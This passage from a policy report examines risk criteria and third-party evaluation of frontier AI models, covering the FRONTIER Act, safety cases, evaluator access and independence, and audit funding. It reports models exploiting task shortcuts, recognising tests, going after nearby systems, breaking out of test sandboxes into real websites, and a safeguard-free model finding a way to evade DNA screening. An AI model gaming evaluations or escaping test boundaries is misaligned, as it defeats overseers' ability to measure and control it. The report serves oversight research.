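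The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly rule the argument out. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse a dangerous answer by showing that similar information is in a library book, but a rival's chatbot wouldn't count as a source. The bill is less clear about practical help with weapons, which counts only if it "is not publicly available". A developer might argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available.

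### As far as reasonably practicable

All the criteria so far allow a company to stop reducing risk once its model meets a threshold, but British safety law doesn't. Since 1974, employers have had to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that "reasonably practicable" means an employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

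Suppose an attack of the kind in the table would cause $20 billion in damage. A new filter would cut the model's marginal risk from 0.05 to 0.02 percentage points, which is worth 0.03% of $20 billion, or $6 million a year. If the filter costs $3 million a year, the developer must install it, even though the model has passed the marginal test. The developer would probably have to install it even at $8 million, because the cost would exceed the benefit but not grossly.

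The rule becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper, without anyone having to amend it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", but it doesn't apply this duty to general-purpose models as such.

On its own, the rule sets no upper limit on risk. If no affordable safeguard exists, a very dangerous model can pass, which is one reason British regulators also have limits such as 1 in 5,000. The rule also works best in industries with settled good practice. A factory inspector knows what guards other factories put on the same machine, but few people outside the leading AI companies know what a better filter would cost or how well it would work. The companies also have a reason to overstate the cost.

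### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

The FRONTIER Act's criterion is the most permissive of the six, at least on a simple calculation. It would require safeguards "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk", and the comparison must account for the probability and size of both. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for assessments by the licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

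The simplest way to apply the test is to put both sides in dollars:

expected yearly loss = incidents expected per year × loss per incident

Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year, which is not much for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The table shows how often different incidents would have to happen before the losses exceeded the benefits. The losses include $13 million for each death, close to the figure US transport regulators use.

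| Incident | Loss | How often it would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage at the bill's minimum | $1 billion | 10 times a year |
| 51 deaths, just above the bill's minimum | $0.66 billion | 15 times a year |
| A very destructive cyberattack | $100 billion | Once in 10 years |
| A pandemic that kills a million people | $13 trillion | Once in 1,300 years |

An evaluator could therefore have to pass a model that they expect to contribute to nine $1 billion disasters a year. Counting deaths makes little difference near the bill's minimum. Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, about 75,000 times stricter than the second row. The test is demanding only for much larger disasters, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

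The bill doesn't require this calculation, and an IVO could give more weight to deaths than to money. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its benefits. But the bill's wording allows the calculation, and a developer would have good reason to prefer it.

The bill also counts harms more narrowly than benefits. It leaves benefits undefined, so a developer could add up a few minutes saved by each of a hundred million users. Harms count only if a single incident exceeds the minimum, so if a chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate suicides, none of them would count. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage, and harm from the federal government's lawful use of a model is also excluded.

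The choice of baseline matters here as well. Suppose the model from the earlier example brings $10 billion a year in benefits compared with having no AI, but only $500 million compared with rival models. Its developer could use either baseline for both benefits and harms, or pick whichever baseline looks better for each.

| Baseline for benefits | Baseline for risk | Damage from one attack that would make the model fail |
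|---|---|---|
| No AI ($10 billion) | No AI (0.35 points) | About $2.9 trillion |
| Rival models ($500 million) | Rival models (0.05 points) | $1 trillion |
| No AI ($10 billion) | Rival models (0.05 points) | $20 trillion |

At $20 billion an attack, the model passes easily in every row. Mixing the two baselines, as in the last row, makes the test up to 20 times easier to pass, and the bill doesn't forbid it.

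The bill gives nobody the job of estimating benefits. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that AI companies would do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, although they have a strong incentive to release risky systems. That is true of the first decision to release a model. For the largest developers, an IVO would later judge whether the safeguards meet the test, and it could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short. But an IVO would have to get most of its figures on benefits from the developer, and its experts in subjects such as biological weapons would have no special skill in estimating how useful a chatbot is.

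Under an earlier draft, the government's AI testing centre would instead have defined acceptable risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supported the draft. This would have put government in charge of the decision, but it would also have let each administration change the standard.

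Regulators still have good reason to weigh benefits. They approve cancer drugs that kill some patients because the drugs save many more, and they would have to ban those drugs if they counted only risk. Astra's hacking skill, like that of Claude Mythos, is useful to defenders as well as attackers. If regulators weigh benefits as well as risks, they can require more of a dangerous model with few uses than of an equally dangerous one that saves lives.

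Supporters of the bill also like its flexibility. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical criteria written into law today would soon be wrong, and that it is better to let expert evaluators judge what is adequate. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification, praises the bill for holding companies and evaluators to one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. These arguments support leaving test procedures out of the law more strongly than they support leaving out the value of a life or the baseline, which don't go out of date when a new model appears. A regulator could keep the benefit test but set those two figures, add an upper limit on risk, and require any safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

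### Safety cases

A *safety case*, the kind of argument that Chinese officials will review for automated driving, starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and lists the assumptions behind them. A reviewer then decides whether the argument holds. Regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, which, like general-purpose models, are too unusual for a standard test such as a car crash test. A developer can use any kind of evidence, and a reviewer can see from a clear argument where to look for mistakes.

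*Path to Astra* contains most of the parts of a formal safety case, although OpenAI did not present it as one. It does not state most of the assumptions in this table.

| Part | OpenAI's case for releasing Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" |
| Argument | Severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from the model's own unauthorised actions, and the safeguards cover both |
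| Evidence on malicious users | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol; filters and limits on access add protection |
| Evidence on the model's own actions | Astra never went after nearby security systems in tests that tempted it to cheat, while Sol did so in 56% of them; a monitor can stop suspicious activity |
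| Assumptions | Real attackers resemble the testers; Astra behaves the same outside tests; the safeguards don't all fail at once |

A reviewer could begin with the claim, which leaves out both how much risk remains and how much would be too much. Without a limit from one of the other criteria, OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

The argument may also be incomplete because it covers two ways Astra could cause severe harm but leaves out theft. Someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic's policy treats theft as a danger alongside misuse, and a reviewer would ask OpenAI for evidence that its security is good enough to prevent theft.

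At that refusal rate, 85 of every 1,000 attempts to trick the model get past it, so the case depends heavily on the filters. If the filters independently catch 99% of those, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if the tricks that fool the model also fool the filters, all 85 succeed. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests in which people try to defeat all the layers together.

For the model's own actions, the reviewer would want to know how many tests OpenAI ran, because 100 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. They would also look for results that contradict the evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, for example, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets. Astra may have realised that those targets were fake, but it may also have recognised OpenAI's temptations as fake. If OpenAI dismisses the bad result for that reason, it can't take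 the good one at face value.

OpenAI would have to answer these objections before a reviewer could agree with its decision to release Astra, though none of them shows that the decision was wrong. A company that had to answer such objections in writing would probably run better tests.

Safety cases can also give false comfort, because people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry found that the safety case had omitted the hazard that caused the fire, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A reviewer who shares the developer's assumptions will miss the same hazards.

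The value of a safety case therefore depends on who reviews it and how thoroughly. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers of its *risk reports*, which set out the company's reasoning about the dangers of its models. Reviewers are to assess whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, identify where they disagree, and publish their findings. Anthropic has to arrange a review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The company calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

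## What do outside evaluators do, and what access do they need?

People use "third-party evaluation" to mean at least five different jobs: reviewing a developer's safety argument, designing tests, running them, repeating the developer's own tests, and auditing the whole company. If a law requires "independent evaluation" without specifying which job, developers can choose the cheapest.

| Job | What the outsider can vouch for | What remains unknown |
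|---|---|---|
| Design a test | The test measures a particular ability or tendency | Whether developers run it properly, and how a given model does on it |
| Run tests on a model | What the model did under stated conditions | What it would do under other conditions |
| Repeat the developer's tests | The developer reported its results accurately | Whether it chose the right tests |
| Review the developer's reasoning | The conclusions follow from the evidence | Whether the evidence contains mistakes |
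| Audit the company | The company follows the law and its own rules | What its models can do, if nobody has tested them |

Outside evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits, companies and academics, and they sometimes split the work. Scale AI described an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute under which the government could create benchmarks, private firms would run them, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, both designs and runs tests of how long a task a model can complete. Academics often check the tests, as the Princeton researchers did when they found errors in τ-bench.

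Evaluators who repeat a developer's test often find coding errors, biased scoring or results that depend on small differences in wording, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers. Repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing power, so evaluators usually pick a few results to check, such as one that puts a model just below a danger threshold.

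Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could achieve. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could do the same, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results, and changed the training in response (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). This was probably the best use of the reviewers' time, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewing a method can't catch mistakes made while carrying it out.

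Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can give a false impression of the rest. A developer usually has many versions of its models, and the version it sells to the public may behave better than the others. The developer may also protect its public product well but leave the computers that store the model easy to break into.

Outside evaluators doing these jobs do not certify that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of testing that the science was too immature for certification, though it thought outside tests encouraged companies to make more effort.

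### What each kind of access makes checkable

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. This limits which of a developer's claims they can check.

| Access | Claim that an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The public product | It refuses dangerous requests |
| A version without safeguards | The model couldn't give dangerous help even if someone removed its safeguards |
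| Written reasoning and full transcripts | The model solved the task without cheating, and didn't mention suspecting a test |
| Internal workings, with permission to retrain the model | The model isn't hiding an ability or a goal |
| Training data and computing records | The model didn't see the test questions in advance, and the company has no undisclosed models |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | The company followed its own rules when it decided to release the model |

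A model's written reasoning can give evaluators grounds to doubt a good result that they wouldn't find in its answers alone. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it didn't seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised that its motives were being tested, compared with none when Apollo left out the incentive to score low. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes the test, treats this as a reason to be cautious about the good result.

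Access to transcripts can matter just as much. METR first estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Deeper access helps evaluators look for evidence against a claim, but it isn't always enough. Access to internals and training data seemed to determine the outcome of the Anthropic auditing game, yet permission to retrain the models did little to help the auditors in the UK-led study.

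Staff interviews can reveal things that testing a model would not. A company's rules might require its safety team to approve every release, and its files might contain a signed approval for each one. Only the people on the team could tell an auditor that they had one day to read the test results and felt unable to refuse approval.

### An outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. It also supplied a "railfree" version, which had no filters and no trained habit of refusing. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

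Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and every earlier model on three of them. On a test of niche facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. In another test, Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average.

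A task about DNA orders showed most clearly why access matters. Companies that make DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asked Sol to design sequences that would get past the screening. The version that OpenAI planned to release refused. The railfree version found a known method that evaded one commercial screening program on most attempts, although a criminal would find the method inconvenient. A tester with only the release version would have learned that Sol refuses the task, but not whether Sol can do it.

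SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards after the limited release. Sol answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%, so Sol let through at least three times as many high-risk requests as they do.

The report doesn't mention any effect on OpenAI's decision to release the model. The result on safeguards came too late to affect the limited release. SecureBio's findings don't seem to explain why OpenAI restricted access, since the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) attributes the controlled release to the US government. But OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that tests by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems.

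Outsiders can judge such statements only if the developer publishes what it did with each finding. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, when it recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. A testing standard could require the same after every outside evaluation.

### How much time evaluators get

Evaluators have written a voluntary standard for their own working conditions, called AEF-1, through an industry group named the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the main conditions:

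- It asks for a version of the model without filters or safety training, as well as one close to the final product.
- It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
- It publishes which versions it tested and for how long, and says so if this was not enough.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential information, but not unfavourable findings.

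According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. It then got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR. Apollo had three days with the same model. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

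Four days is enough to run a prepared set of automated tests, but not the AI Security Institute's most thorough tier of testing, which can take several weeks. Even automated tests can take more time than evaluators get. When the institute let models process ten times as much text in its hacking exercises, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest amount it tested.

AEF-1 can't force a developer to allow more time, but it led SecureBio to publish how little time it had received, so readers of its assessment can give the findings less weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Evaluators can in principle refuse to work on bad terms, but the developer could then release the model with no outside test.

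### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same name can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verifying. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, including costs they call highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can find | Length and cost | When feasible |
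|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Most of what the company says about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | The parts examined are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Negligence, selective reporting, and differences between policy and practice | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
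| AAL-3 (high) | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

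Suppose a company doesn't tell its auditor about a more powerful model that only its own researchers use. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the company's list of models and never learn of it. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff and sees samples of computing records, which might expose the model if the company forgot to list it, but probably wouldn't if the company was deliberately hiding it.

An AAL-3 auditor would check how a company used all its computers. One with 100,000 AI chips has 9 million chip-days to account for over 90 days. If its records of training, research and customer use add up to only 8.1 million, the auditor would ask how it used the other 900,000, which is enough to run 30,000 chips for a month. The explanation might be idle machines or careless records, but it might also be an undisclosed model.

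At AAL-4, the auditor wouldn't rely on the company's records even for this. Several independent teams would inspect the hardware without warning and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" because the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They want developers to start piloting the higher levels now. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in more of them. But they acknowledge that the lower levels can detect little.

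Outside evaluation still needs to improve a great deal. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. SecureBio and Apollo tested Astra for days, which is less time than even an AAL-1 audit normally takes. Their tests also covered one model but not the company's decisions about it, which an AAL-1 audit examines to a limited extent.

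### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment should supplement internal testing "where appropriate". It considers outsiders most valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the developer lacks expertise because the subject is highly specialised or secret. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks checking selected internal results may be enough.

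This would direct scarce evaluators to the models that seem most dangerous. But the developer's own tests determine how dangerous a model seems. If those tests miss an ability, the developer will see little need for the outsiders who might have found it. The forum's members are also the companies that outsiders would examine.

The most obvious reason developers limit access is to protect their secrets. Their models and training methods are valuable, and thieves have stolen AI research from at least two leading companies. An evaluator who works for several developers could also pass secrets from one to another. OpenAI requires evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its written approval before they publish. It says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy. But its published contract terms treat the evaluator's own findings as confidential, which seems to give OpenAI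 the power to withhold unfavourable results. AEF-1's rule against removing unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce against such a contract. A law could resolve this by letting evaluators send their full findings to the regulator, whatever the contract said.

Security is another reason, and events in 2026 strengthened it. In July, models that outsiders were testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards off, went beyond the boundaries of two tests. In one test, the UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the exercise realistic, and models took actions on real outside services. In the other, the security company Irregular had connected its test to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into a real website it mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) responded in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* by promising to review when outsiders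 may use the internet or reduced safeguards, and how they should isolate, monitor and stop a test.

Stricter rules for such tests are justified. But the incidents don't show that developers should do this testing alone, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test as well. If a developer responded by refusing to share a version without safeguards, outside evaluators would lose the access that made SecureBio's test of Sol informative.

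Developers also have release schedules. Evaluators want to test a near-final version of the product, which may exist only shortly before release, and a company that waits 20 business days gives its competitors four more weeks to work on their own products. Developers can postpone a release, however, as OpenAI did when it held Astra back.

Several proposals would reduce these conflicts:

- *Controlled rooms and computers.* Auditors could work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors, as buyers' advisers do before a merger. Only part of the team might see the most sensitive files.
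- *Protected computing.* Software can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its inner workings, while the developer can't see the questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.
- *Earlier tests.* The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at several points in a model's life. Evaluators could then do the slow work on an early version and use the last few days to check what had changed.
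- *Penalties for refusing access.* Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

The last proposal would probably change developers' incentives the most. A company now loses nothing by refusing to show its training records, but it might reconsider if the published audit had to state that nobody could confirm its claims.

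### Government and private testers

Neither government institutes nor private evaluators have a clear lead in technical skill. The UK institute's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every kind of malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack for it. Governments have more trouble keeping skilled staff because private organisations can pay more and hire faster.

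Governments have an advantage as evaluators because they have access to classified information. Evaluators can better judge whether a model would help a terrorist group make a weapon if they know which groups are trying and what they lack. Intelligence agencies may know this, but they can't share it with most private laboratories. Some test questions about weapons would also be dangerous to show to anyone without clearance.

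Testers' legal powers vary more between countries than between public and private testers. The European Commission can examine a model without its developer's consent, but the American and British institutes can't. Illinois gives private auditors a right of access that neither institute has. A legislature can therefore give strong powers to either kind of tester, though only a public body is likely to get the power to stop a release.

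Testing capacity is short everywhere. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Scale AI argues that governments would find it slow and costly to build enough testing capacity of their own. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells testing, but Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and want private organisations to carry out most audits under rules that governments set and enforce. They add that if one agency did all the auditing, politicians could more easily use it against companies they disliked.

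That division makes sense for most of the work, with governments keeping the tests that need classified information. Its main weakness is that private evaluators currently depend on developers for access and often for income. Government institutes also depend on developers for access, but not for income.

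## Who should choose, pay and license the evaluators?

Developers usually choose their own evaluators, decide what the evaluators can see, and sometimes pay them. An evaluator that writes a harsh report might not be chosen to test the developer's next model.

Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

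METR's case shows that refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but the companies let it use their models for free, including unreleased ones. NPR reported that METR acknowledged this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees.

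These ties can affect what an evaluator publishes. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, although a regulator would find such comparisons useful. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report on their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, and nothing suggests that they are false. But most evaluators disclose less than METR, so readers usually can't tell what an evaluator left out to protect a relationship.

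### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

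Having Accenture evaluate AI safety inside Anthropic could solve much of the access problem, but it makes the conflict of interest worse because Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Anthropic agrees that it shouldn't pay evaluators directly in the long term, and would prefer funding from "pooled or government sources" (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

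Who controls publication matters as much as who pays the evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. If that applies to Faculty, the first embedded evaluator, then Faculty needs permission from Anthropic, its client, to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. That helps, but the confirmation rule still weakens staff interviews, which are most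 valuable when employees contradict the company's account.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and the work worthwhile, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A developer that sets the scope of an assessment can exclude questions it doesn't want examined, even if the assessors are honest.

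### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Plants in heavily polluting industries there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator for two years.

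Researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for new rules. Those plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

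Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. But because the trial introduced most of the changes together, it can't show whether assignment, payment or repeat checks mattered most.

The finding that auditors skew their reports in favor of clients who choose and pay them probably applies to AI too, but it is less clear that the remedy does. Competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas an engineer can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again. A regulator could still repeat the parts of an evaluation that have a definite answer, such as a benchmark score or a count of failures in the logs, and could test evaluators on models with planted flaws. Neither check would catch an evaluator who ran every test correctly but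 judged a weak safety argument too leniently.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The AI field has a few dozen, and most specialise. Drawing from all of them might send experts on deception to test for biological weapons, so a regulator would have to draw within each specialty. If three groups can test for biological risks, each would examine a given developer about a third of the time. They would still know the company's staff, but the company could no longer punish them by choosing someone else. Random assignment makes no difference if only one group is qualified.

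Finally, Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, but an AI developer can usually refuse access to an assigned evaluator it dislikes. For assignment to work, the law would have to require developers to admit the evaluators assigned to them.

### Three failures elsewhere

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost business. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Congress did create an office to examine the agencies every year. Sellers still generally choose and pay the agencies.

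Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a different conflict of interest. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. The following year, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

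The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it made a flight-control system more powerful, but FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congress then required the FAA to approve the employees it relies on and allowed it to fine manufacturers' managers for pressuring them. Embedded AI evaluators would not be employed by the company they evaluate, but they would also depend on it for information. A regulator that relied on them would need enough experts of its own to notice when information was missing.

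None of these reforms stopped the client from paying. Congress mostly added supervision and banned the worst conflicts, which was easier than building a new payment system for an established industry. AI auditing is small enough that legislators could still choose a different payment system.

### Five designs

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market of licensed verifiers (Fathom, FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | Developers can pick the most lenient |
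| State assignment (California's November recommendations) | State officials | AI companies | Too few evaluators; officials may have favourites |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | Companies can stay out |
| Overseer of auditors (Brundage and colleagues) | The developer, under standard terms | Not settled | The developer keeps some influence |
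| Direct government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Shortage of experts; political pressure |

Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues that a marketplace would reward evaluators for being rigorous and continuously improving their methods. That could happen if their customers want rigour. An insurer or a hospital that buys an AI system might want it, because it suffers if the system fails. But under the FRONTIER Act the customer is the developer, which has much less reason to want rigour when it needs a favourable assessment to avoid trouble with the government. Competition would then favour speed and leniency, as it did among rating agencies, unless the licensing authority removed the worst evaluators.

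California's experts asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, which would copy the part of the Gujarat trial that most directly removes the developer's leverage. According to CalMatters, the experts also want a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. CalCompute may deserve the money, but a surcharge on fees adds more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one. A levy based on a company's size or spending would avoid this problem.

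A levy could be small relative to what developers spend on AI. The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act each spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from each developer. That would fund about three audits at $1 million each, the minimum Brundage and colleagues give for their second level of assurance.

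*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees and match auditors to audits. This is close to the Gujarat design, except that paying the fees would be voluntary. The most careless developers have the least reason to join, so a regulator would need to make membership compulsory or valuable, for example by requiring it for government contracts.

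Pooled funds also need separate management, which stops the largest contributors from steering the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that separate management can ease antitrust concerns when competitors pay into the same fund, and cites the AI Safety Fund, which an outside institute ran at first.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before people who move between AI companies and auditors can work on related matters. Because there is little evidence on alternative ways to pay auditors, they recommend research rather than a particular method. Insurers are one promising source of money,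 since an insurer that relies on a bad audit may have to pay for the damage. However, the damage from a pandemic would far exceed what any insurer could pay, so this incentive is weakest for the most severe harms.

Government testers answer to politicians. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and gives this as a reason to use private auditors. But the government would also oversee the federation's proposed clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted to help or punish a company could pressure the clearinghouse instead.

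A public body could combine several of these designs by assigning licensed private evaluators, paying them from a levy and repeating some of their work. The evidence is best for assignment and repeat checks, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires neither.

### What a licence would require

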